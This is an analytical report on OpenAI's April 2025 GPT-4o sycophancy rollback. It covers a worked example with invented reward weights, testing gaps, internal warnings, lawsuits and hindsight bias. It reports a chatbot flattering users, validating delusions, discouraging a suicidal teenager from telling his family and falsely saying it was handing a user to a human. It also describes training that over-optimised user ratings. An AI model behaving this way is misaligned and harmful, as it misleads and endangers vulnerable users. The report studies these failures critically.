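OpenAI added a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and the other changes together had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measured or how much weight either signal had, so any example of how small a shift would be enough to increase sycophancy has to use invented numbers.

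Let P be a reply's score on the primary signal, T its score on the thumbs signal, and w the share of the total that the thumbs signal gets. The total reward is

R = (1 − w) × P + w × T

Suppose an honest reply scores P = 0.8 and T = 0.5, and a flattering one scores P = 0.6 and T = 0.9. Before the update, w is 0.

| Share of the thumbs signal, w | Honest reply | Flattering reply | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
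| 0 (old weights) | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honest |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | Honest, barely |
| 0.4 (new weights) | 0.68 | 0.72 | Flattering |

The flattering reply overtakes the honest one when w exceeds one third, because it scores 0.4 higher on the thumbs signal and only 0.2 lower on the primary signal. This happens even if the primary signal itself doesn't change, because raising w reduces that signal's weight in the combined score.

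In the same example, changes that are harmless one at a time can do damage together. With w at 0.3, the honest reply leads by 0.02. Suppose two further changes, say to memory and to the freshness of the data, each add 0.015 to the flattering reply's total. Either one alone leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.005, but both together put the flattering reply ahead by 0.01. A team that tested these two changes and the change to w separately would have approved all three.

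In real training, flattery can win at a lower w than this, because the model isn't choosing between two fixed replies. It can keep the honest answer and put a compliment in front. If that lowers P only to 0.78 and raises T to 0.8, the version with the compliment beats the plain one once w exceeds about 6%. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". "Always" is too strong, but a model can certainly learn to praise people more easily than it can learn to be right more often. He thinks OpenAI's thumbs signal proved too easy to over-optimise, meaning that training kept raising the score after higher scores had stopped meaning better answers.

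OpenAI said the signal was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is reasonable, though users may also give a thumbs-down to a correct answer they did not want to hear.

It is unclear how new this use of user ratings was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings in this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, read the post the same way. Yet three days earlier OpenAI had described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a routine part of how it teaches its models to apply the Model Spec. Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly, for example to select training examples, and now turned them into a reward. This has some bearing on blame, because OpenAI had more reason for alarm if it was letting 500 million people's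 clicks reward its model for the first time than if it was slightly changing the weight of an existing signal.

Memory, the third ingredient, lets ChatGPT use stored information from a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI wrote that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. The blog post *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* predicts that memory makes flattery more effective, because the model can tailor its answers to what a particular person finds flattering. This is plausible but hard to check. Lambert points out that OpenAI would have to test such features on invented users with realistic histories, and that no set of them could cover everyone.

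OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment", which was fair caution only a week after the rollout. Measuring how much each change contributed would require retraining the model with one change left out at a time and comparing the results, which OpenAI did not report doing. The thumbs signal is the most likely main cause, since it fits the earlier experiments on training with users' ratings, but OpenAI did not blame it alone.

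### What the checks before release showed

OpenAI has described the results of its checks only in general terms, saying that the offline evaluations, including those on behaviour, "generally looked good". These evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, but none in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy, so good results were very weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic.

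The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly dealt with direct harm by malicious users, such as requests for help with a crime. GPT-4o's worst replies went to people who meant no harm. OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, which might have caught a reply like the one about medication, but it did not report how the update did on those tests. It also had tests for made-up facts and deception, which it used mainly to track progress. A supposedly subtle update to a year-old model would not obviously have qualified for red teaming.

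In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI measures this by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two replies people prefer side by side, and by how much they use the product. All three measure whether people enjoy the answers, and the new reward signal was also based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was therefore testing the model partly on the same ratings it had trained the model to earn, which made a good result almost certain.

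The warning came from the expert testers who try out each new model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* states that testers had been told to focus on tone, but OpenAI did not write that.

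If sycophancy was not "flagged", perhaps the testers did not report it, or perhaps nobody had asked them to look for it. In the second case, OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while without telling the people best placed to notice it. A complaint about tone is also close to a complaint about flattery, since a tester who finds a chatbot gushing may well write that its style has changed.

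OpenAI wrote that it then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked the model. Lambert has some sympathy with this decision. He estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before such a release, and researchers have learned to trust measurements over gut feelings. Models often seem odd in ways that are hard to describe, and testers can't always tell whether the oddness matters.

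Besides launching or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have delayed it, asked the testers what felt off and then measured it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* treats this as the minimum, arguing that a company may overrule its testers only once it knows what is bothering them. Georgetown Law lists two public collections of prompts for measuring sycophancy, so OpenAI did not have to write its own. A delay would also have caused little disruption, because OpenAI had not announced the update and thought it minor, so nobody outside the company was waiting for it.

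Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but he also asks what they would have shown. A simple comparison with the previous version would probably have been enough to reveal the problem, because GPT-4o praised nearly everybody. Sycophancy that affects fewer users is much harder to detect, and models in earlier experiments had passed standard sycophancy tests while giving some users terrible advice.

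### What OpenAI said it had and had not foreseen

In its post of 29 April, OpenAI wrote hardly anything about whether it could have foreseen the problem. It blamed its reliance on short-term feedback, which helps explain why the ratings misled the company but not why nobody acted on the model's flattery before launch. Willison called the post "relatively thin".

Three days later OpenAI was much franker, writing that "we've had discussions about risks related to sycophancy in GPT‑4o for a while" and that the Model Spec explicitly discouraged this behaviour. So OpenAI knew of this risk in GPT-4o before the update. It did not say when the discussions began, who took part or what they concluded. Georgetown Law listed what the company knew as its first open question.

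Later in the same post, OpenAI wrote that it "can't predict every issue". It distinguished the severe risks it already tests for, such as cyberattacks, from "more subtle or emerging issues, like changes in tone or style", which it may only discover once people are using the model. This is true in general, but it does not excuse what happened in April 2025, because OpenAI had anticipated sycophancy. The company had talked about it and written a rule against it, but had not tested for it. Adler hoped that OpenAI would now have a test for every goal in the Model Spec, which is a much smaller task than predicting every issue.

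The sentence covers part of what happened. OpenAI could not have known that this combination of changes would produce this much flattery, and its remark that each change had looked good on its own is believable. But it could have predicted that rewarding the model more for pleasing users might make it more sycophantic, and that its existing checks would not detect this.

OpenAI also wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". It said it had seen less of this a year earlier, when such use was not "a primary focus". This change does not explain why launching the update was, as OpenAI admitted earlier in the post, "the wrong call". The decision was wrong because OpenAI gave too little weight to its testers in April 2025.

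OpenAI said it "didn't see as much" personal use a year earlier, which implies that it saw some, and it then had a year to notice the growth. It already had researchers working on emotional reliance and was already testing answers about suicide, so it evidently expected some people to bring their troubles to ChatGPT. Growth in personal use explains why flattery had become more dangerous, but it does little to explain why OpenAI missed the flattery, which was just as plain in answers about business plans and outlines.

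Jessica (2025), in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, offers a less kind explanation. She speculates that OpenAI may have preferred to think of its models as super-intelligent agents, and so did not want to acknowledge that people were using them for emotional support. She also finds it naive to have treated a model's personality as separate from safety, when there had been plenty of public discussion of chatbots persuading people of things that aren't true.

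She then argues the other side, writing that hindsight is always perfect and that it is harder to predict what a change of tone will do than what will happen if a model hands out specific dangerous information. A company can check whether a model explains how to make a poison, but it is much less obvious what to check when a model becomes a bit warmer, and Jessica doubts that people's judgments of the right amount of warmth are stable. This is probably the best defence of OpenAI's old process, though it is weakened by the fact that at least one tester objected.

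### Responsibility and promises

OpenAI blamed nobody else in either post. It wrote "We fell short" in the first and accepted responsibility in the second for misreading users' feedback. It did not argue, as it could have, that users got the chatbot their feedback had favored. OpenAI did not say in either post who approved the launch or whether anybody had argued against it.

OpenAI's promises in the first post were mostly vague. The company said it would refine its training and system prompts, build more "guardrails" for honesty, let more users test models early, expand its evaluations and give more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". It also said it would let people choose among several default personalities. That choice helps users who find flattery annoying, but not a user who enjoys it and is about to stop taking their medication.

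The promises of 2 May went further, and most of them correspond to a fault that OpenAI had just described:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even on the strength of testers' impressions.
- It would add evaluations of sycophancy to the release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests.
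- It would sometimes run an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates, with an account of their known limitations.

Outsiders can check the last promise by reading the release notes, but they can't easily check the others because the public never hears about launches that OpenAI blocks. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

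*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* notes that OpenAI did not commit to stop using the thumbs signal as a reward. Lowe thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that a model that cheats on a mathematics reward gives technically correct but useless answers, whereas a model that cheats on a reward from users "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS".

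OpenAI didn't explain why it kept the signal at a lower weight, though it may have had good reasons. The ratings do carry information about bad answers, and in the invented example above, the honest reply still scores higher than the outright flattering one at a weight of 0.3. OpenAI also promised to weight long-term satisfaction, but this replaces one measure of how pleased users are with another, and a person who has come to depend on a flattering chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

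### Did the quick repair show that the process worked?

On the most favourable reading, OpenAI released a faulty update, noticed the problem within three days, withdrew the update within five and explained what had happened within nine. Software companies accept that some faults will reach users and judge themselves by how fast they respond. Willison compared OpenAI's second post to a good report on a service outage. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) made the same comparison and credited the company for its transparency. Lambert thought that OpenAI had "handled the response very well", and that it was in some ways impressive that such things don't happen more often, given how little information the laboratories have to go on. OpenAI came close to this view when it wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, which it then fixes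 quickly.

OpenAI responded quickly, and its second post contains admissions that Microsoft never made about Bing Chat. But the checks meant to protect people before launch had produced a warning, and OpenAI had overruled it. It took complaints from users, who were already getting the bad advice, to get the problem fixed.

OpenAI also released the update to everyone in two days, whereas Microsoft had first opened Bing Chat to a limited group. OpenAI's equivalent was the A/B test, and it misread the result. If OpenAI had followed the small test with a release to a few per cent of users and waited a week, the same complaints would probably have appeared with far fewer people exposed. A rollback can't undo what people have already done on the model's advice.

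The speed of the rollback also depended on luck, because the flattery was so crude that people joked about it. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, wrote that the fuss was about GPT-4o being "really, really bad at being a sycophant", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Subtler flattery would not have been so widely mocked on Reddit by the weekend. Jang acknowledged that some users liked the outgoing, emoji-filled style, particularly for brainstorming. If the update had been a little milder, the A/B test would have looked just as good, the testers might have said nothing, and OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to withdraw it.

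Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in the field believed that OpenAI made the chatbot flattering on purpose and withdrew the update only because of the reaction. He disagrees, saying that the people he knows who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading laboratories are busy with other problems and are not trying to keep users hooked. Jang also said that the behaviour was unintended. Both accounts come from inside or near the industry, but they fit the evidence better than the claim that the flattery was deliberate. OpenAI had published a rule against this behaviour, and a company that wanted a flattering chatbot would be unlikely to make one so easy to ridicule.

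Georgetown Law suggests that OpenAI had been neglecting safety in general. It notes that many safety researchers left during 2024, that the Financial Times reported on 10 April 2025 that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing, and that on 15 April OpenAI revised its safety framework, dropping mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before release. But OpenAI describes a missing test and a bad decision, and no public evidence connects either to the cuts. Testers examined this model, and more hours of the same testing would not have helped if managers had still preferred the A/B results.

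*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* calls the mistakes "five-alarm-fire-level" and complains that OpenAI tests only for particular faults, so its new sycophancy test will do nothing about the next one. This is partly unfair, because OpenAI also promised to let testers' impressions block a launch, which is meant for faults that nobody has written a test for. The post quotes John Pressman, who objects that OpenAI gave too little detail for anyone to know whether this was a small deployment mistake or something far more serious. The post replies that OpenAI gave good information about its decision to launch, enough to condemn the process, but agrees that outsiders know less about how the model became sycophantic.

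## What reporting and lawsuits have added about GPT-4o

Until November 2025, most of what outsiders knew about the decision to launch the April update came from OpenAI's two posts. That month the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation for which it interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Lawsuits over the deaths and breakdowns of ChatGPT users have added more, though much of that material is one side's allegations.

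### The version called HH

Engineers made many candidates for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. One version, which staff came to call HH, did best in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for the "vibe check" that OpenAI had described in May. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off because it was too prone to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in exaggerated language. OpenAI released HH even though, according to three employees, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

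The Slack channel is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. If the channel existed before the launch, the testers had identified the fault by name. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel before they describe the launch, but they do not say when it was created. OpenAI's statement could also be literally true if the team discussed sycophancy among themselves and reported only that the model felt off.

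The investigation also reported that by April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. He said that tracking such figures had been controversial inside OpenAI when the company began doing it in early 2023. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, told the paper that OpenAI looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

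That is often true, but dependence also raises the return rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of users return each day, and that a new version changes nothing for 99 users in 100 but makes the other so attached that they return on 90% of days. The overall rate rises from 30% to 30.6%, which would look like a small but reliable improvement in a large A/B test.

The article doesn't say how far HH beat its rivals, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how tempting the result was. The detail about daily returns comes only from four unnamed employees, though that is a fair number. OpenAI itself had already admitted the broader claim, that good measurements outweighed the testers' doubts.

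OpenAI's account also leaves out two smaller points. The rollback returned users to GG, a version from late March that they had already been complaining about. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. When HH failed, OpenAI had also already begun building the sycophancy tests it lacked.

### Earlier signs inside OpenAI

In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of odd emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants to investigate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed this and said the emails had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before".

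These emails are a better warning than the Reddit complaints about tone, because they reached the top of the company about a month before the update. They were private until November. The people who wrote them were delighted with ChatGPT and all counted as satisfied customers by OpenAI's usual measures, so someone had to read the emails to see a danger in them. It is unclear what the lieutenants found, or whether they told the people choosing between versions.

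OpenAI's staff had argued about emotional dependence as early as 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Replika, an app that let people create chatbot friends, ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues shared her worry, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together.

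Krueger told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back had presented risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this in 2025, when the harm was already known, but memos and Slack messages from the time apparently record the debate. She had foreseen that vulnerable people would rely on a chatbot and that it might fail them. Her warning was about this kind of harm, but not about thumbs-up ratings, and nobody could have learned from it that HH was worse than GG.

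In the autumn of 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may talk to a chatbot more. Still, the finding, which OpenAI's own researchers had helped to produce, was a good reason to distrust a measure that rewards heavier use.

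OpenAI could not tell how common the disturbing conversations were, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These are cases that journalists could find, so they are little help in estimating the true number.

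### What has to be foreseeable in court

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their son Adam, 16, had died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended.

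Adam Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the update of 25 April, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' case is about GPT-4o as OpenAI launched it in May 2024 and changed it over the following months. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC, blurs this distinction. It quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence about the product Adam used, but OpenAI wrote that sentence about HH. At most, the admission is relevant to his last two weeks, when the milder GG was in service.

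The Raines' claims involve foreseeability in three ways. Two of the claims are for strict liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages even if it was not careless.

| Claim | What has to be foreseeable or knowable | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design (strict liability) | The way the person used the product | Adam used GPT-4o in a reasonably foreseeable manner |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | The danger, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time | OpenAI knew or should have known from its safety team, outside experts, its monitoring and industry research |
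| Negligence | The harm, and the sort of person who might suffer it | Vulnerable users, especially minors, would come to depend on GPT-4o and turn to it in a crisis |

The first claim requires the least proof of foresight. Under California law, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. The plaintiffs have to prove only that OpenAI could expect a teenager to confide in a chatbot, not that anyone at the company foresaw the danger. That would be difficult to deny, since people had already confided in Replika, an earlier chatbot.

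Published research matters most to the second claim, because a danger can be knowable even if nobody at the company had read about it. Sharma's team showed in 2023, before GPT-4o existed, that commercial assistants flatter their users. None of that work dealt with a suicidal teenager, so OpenAI could argue that it made flattery knowable but not this danger.

In their negligence claim, the Raines describe the harm broadly, as depending on the chatbot and turning to it in a crisis. Krueger had described it just as broadly, and foresight of such a general harm is much easier to prove than foresight of any particular conversation.

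### The warnings in the complaint

Most of the internal warnings that the Raines allege concern the May 2024 launch. They say that Altman moved it up to the day before a Google event, that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week, and that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. Public statements support the claim that OpenAI hurried. One employee said of the launch, "We basically failed at the process", and Jan Leike, who led a safety team and resigned that month, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But these statements do not show that anyone warned of emotional dependence or flattery, and Leike's team worked on catastrophic risks from much more powerful systems.

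Other allegations are more relevant but weaker as evidence. The Raines allege "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but cannot yet prove it, that internal reports after May 2024 showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises and self-harm. This seems to conflict with the Times's finding that OpenAI was not yet looking for such conversations. The Raines also say that OpenAI's automatic filters flagged 377 messages in Adam's account for self-harm. That claim and the Times's finding could both be true if software scored the messages and nobody looked at the scores.

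The complaint's best documentary evidence is OpenAI's published rules. In 2022 the company told ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate content, including anything that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In the Model Spec of May 2024, it instead told ChatGPT to give people in distress room to feel heard, to point them to help, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In the February 2025 revision, in which it also warned against doling out praise, OpenAI kept the last instruction and moved self-harm from the list of forbidden content to a section on taking extra care.

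The Raines call this a deliberate removal of a safety rule to increase engagement. The documents prove that the rule changed, but not why. A flat refusal can also hurt someone who is reaching out, and the 2025 text still forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm. As reproduced in the complaint, the 2022 definition covered content that promotes or depicts self-harm, which is narrower than the ban on any discussion that the Raines take it to be.

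The Raines make a stronger allegation about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. They read the report OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025 as showing that the company had originally tested GPT-4o with single questions, and that it scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions. The score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. The Raines treat this as proof that OpenAI had known all along, but OpenAI said only that it had learned this "over time" and gave no date.

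OpenAI had a good opportunity to learn about the risks of long conversations in February 2023, when Microsoft blamed long sessions for Bing Chat's behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the episode set off a discussion inside OpenAI about how such models might manipulate people. If the Raines are right about the tests, OpenAI released GPT-4o fifteen months later without checking whether its safeguards held up in a long conversation.

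### The November suits and OpenAI's defence

More families and users sued over GPT-4o in November 2025. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide, make some of the same claims as the Raines. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they also allege that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged suicide through its design, for instance by having ChatGPT act as an unlicensed therapist. They further allege that ChatGPT told him it was handing him over to a human when it was not. To prove that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged suicide, they would need evidence of what it intended, which is much harder to get than evidence of what it could have foreseen.

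On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy grouped the Raine case with others as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases so that one court can manage them together (Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). The group had twelve cases, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The order does not rule on the merits of the suits.

OpenAI's filings in these proceedings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", the National Law Review reports. If a court agrees that it is not a product, the strict liability claims fail, because the law behind them covers only products. The article exaggerates in calling this point decisive, since a person can also sue over a carelessly provided service, and foreseeability would then matter more. In an earlier case against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the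 complaint was about specific features of its design.

In a different set of lawsuits, over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued directly about what it could have foreseen. Survivors and victims' families say that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that OpenAI also argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 25 November, in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the plaintiffs' amended suits as well.

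This defence is that nobody could have foreseen the details of this man's plan. It is reasonable where a third party commits a crime, but it would carry less weight in the Raine case, where the person harmed was the user and the parents say the company's own software had flagged the danger hundreds of times.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in August 2025. Both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. On 13 April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the Soelberg estate's suit merely because Adams's estate was suing in state court. He did not decide whether the model caused Adams's death or Soelberg's, but he thought these might be different questions, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

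### The states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "suppressing internal safety warnings". Later that month, a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI, which told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). New York's demand for documents explicitly covers sycophancy, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

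On 14 October eight more states sued, each in its own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections for younger users. Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) says the allegations remain unproven in court and reports dozens of private suits. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

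The states rely on consumer protection law, so their central question is whether OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while failing to disclose risks it knew about. Internal documents would be the best evidence. A demand like New York's could reveal the date of the Slack channel, HH's return figures and what Altman's lieutenants thought of the emails in March.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and made it the default in place of GPT-4o. The new model was less validating and challenged delusional thinking, and the company says an update in October made it better at recognising people in distress. OpenAI also began searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm.

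Hill and Valentino-DeVries report two outside comparisons of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI responded that it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI before found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, except when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. These tests of how a model treats people in trouble overlap with tests of sycophancy, but they do not measure whether GPT-5 still praises a bad business plan.

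OpenAI also found that, in a sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some people in any large population are psychotic or manic, so the first figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made worse. Without the same count for GPT-4o, we can't tell from either figure whether the new model helped.

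The pressure that had favoured HH continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The same month Altman announced a version that would behave "more like what people liked about 4o", but said this was only for people who wanted it and "not because we are usage-maxxing".

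GPT-4o stayed available for months after GPT-5 replaced it as the default. In November 2025 OpenAI told outside developers that their access to one version would end on 16 February 2026, but a spokesperson said this timetable did not apply to ChatGPT, according to a report relayed by Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Innovation Attorney writes that OpenAI retired several GPT-4o variants that February and cited the sycophancy problem. That reason needs confirmation from OpenAI. If it is right, OpenAI withdrew the model almost ten months after the April rollback, for the same problem that had prompted it.

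## Hindsight, false alarms and what could not be predicted

A defender of Microsoft and OpenAI can accept nearly everything about the earlier warnings and still deny that anyone should have foreseen the failures. Tay, Bing Chat and GPT-4o are famous because they went wrong, and people then searched old papers, blog posts and support forums for anything that resembled what had happened. So much had been written about chatbots that they were bound to find something. Nobody searches this way when a chatbot behaves well. XiaoIce and ChatGPT were released despite much the same warnings, and neither became notorious for abusing its users.

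A defender of the developers can add that most warnings concerned other dangers, and that the developers could not have known which ones would matter. Ganguli's team had told them that a model's behaviour in particular cases was unpredictable. Psychologists have also measured how badly people judge what was foreseeable once they know the outcome.

### Experiments on hindsight

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, each student read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The war had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war had ended, but each group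 was told a different outcome, so three of them read something false. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning. Those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six versions with four events, which allowed 24 comparisons. The reported outcome seemed more likely in every comparison, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that something had happened roughly doubled its apparent odds.

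The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. It scored 5.78 among students who believed the British had won, 4.28 among those who did not know the outcome, and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Hindsight can likewise make an old warning look more important than it did when it was written. Gupta's forum post predates the launch and looks like crucial evidence to a reader of Roose's column, but a sensible person might have seen it as a mere oddity in January 2023.

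In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and tried to answer as if they had not. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed how students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high.

Fischhoff also describes a study in which students estimated beforehand the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher chances than they really had to the events they thought had happened. Later recollections of what people at OpenAI had warned about could contain the same error.

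Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failure may be the same study listed twice, because its reported conclusion is worded almost identically.

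Other studies suggest that hindsight bias depends on how researchers ask. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable once they knew the outcome, though they still misremembered their own predictions. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who first judged an outcome with hindsight gave it a 59% chance, then lowered this to 49% when asked how it would have looked beforehand. Hindsight bias is therefore a good reason to give less weight to any claim that a failure was obvious, but people can partly correct for it.

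### Signals and noise

The political historian Roberta Wohlstetter had made a similar argument about a much larger failure. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she asked how Japan could surprise the United States in December 1941 although American intelligence was reading secret Japanese codes. She argued that the important signals lay among a mass of incomplete and conflicting information, which she called noise. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote, but beforehand it has several possible meanings. Fischhoff remarks in *Judgment and Decision Making* that her book strongly influenced his experiments.

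Many warnings before Bing Chat's launch were about other risks. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses Propaganda and Hacking Risks, Researchers Say* (2023) appeared on 11 January, less than four weeks before the launch. It mentioned critics who feared that scammers, stalkers and hackers would use ChatGPT. It also mentioned a new report in which researchers, including some of OpenAI's own policy researchers, said that language models would probably transform online propaganda. A Microsoft manager who followed this news would have worried about criminals and propagandists.

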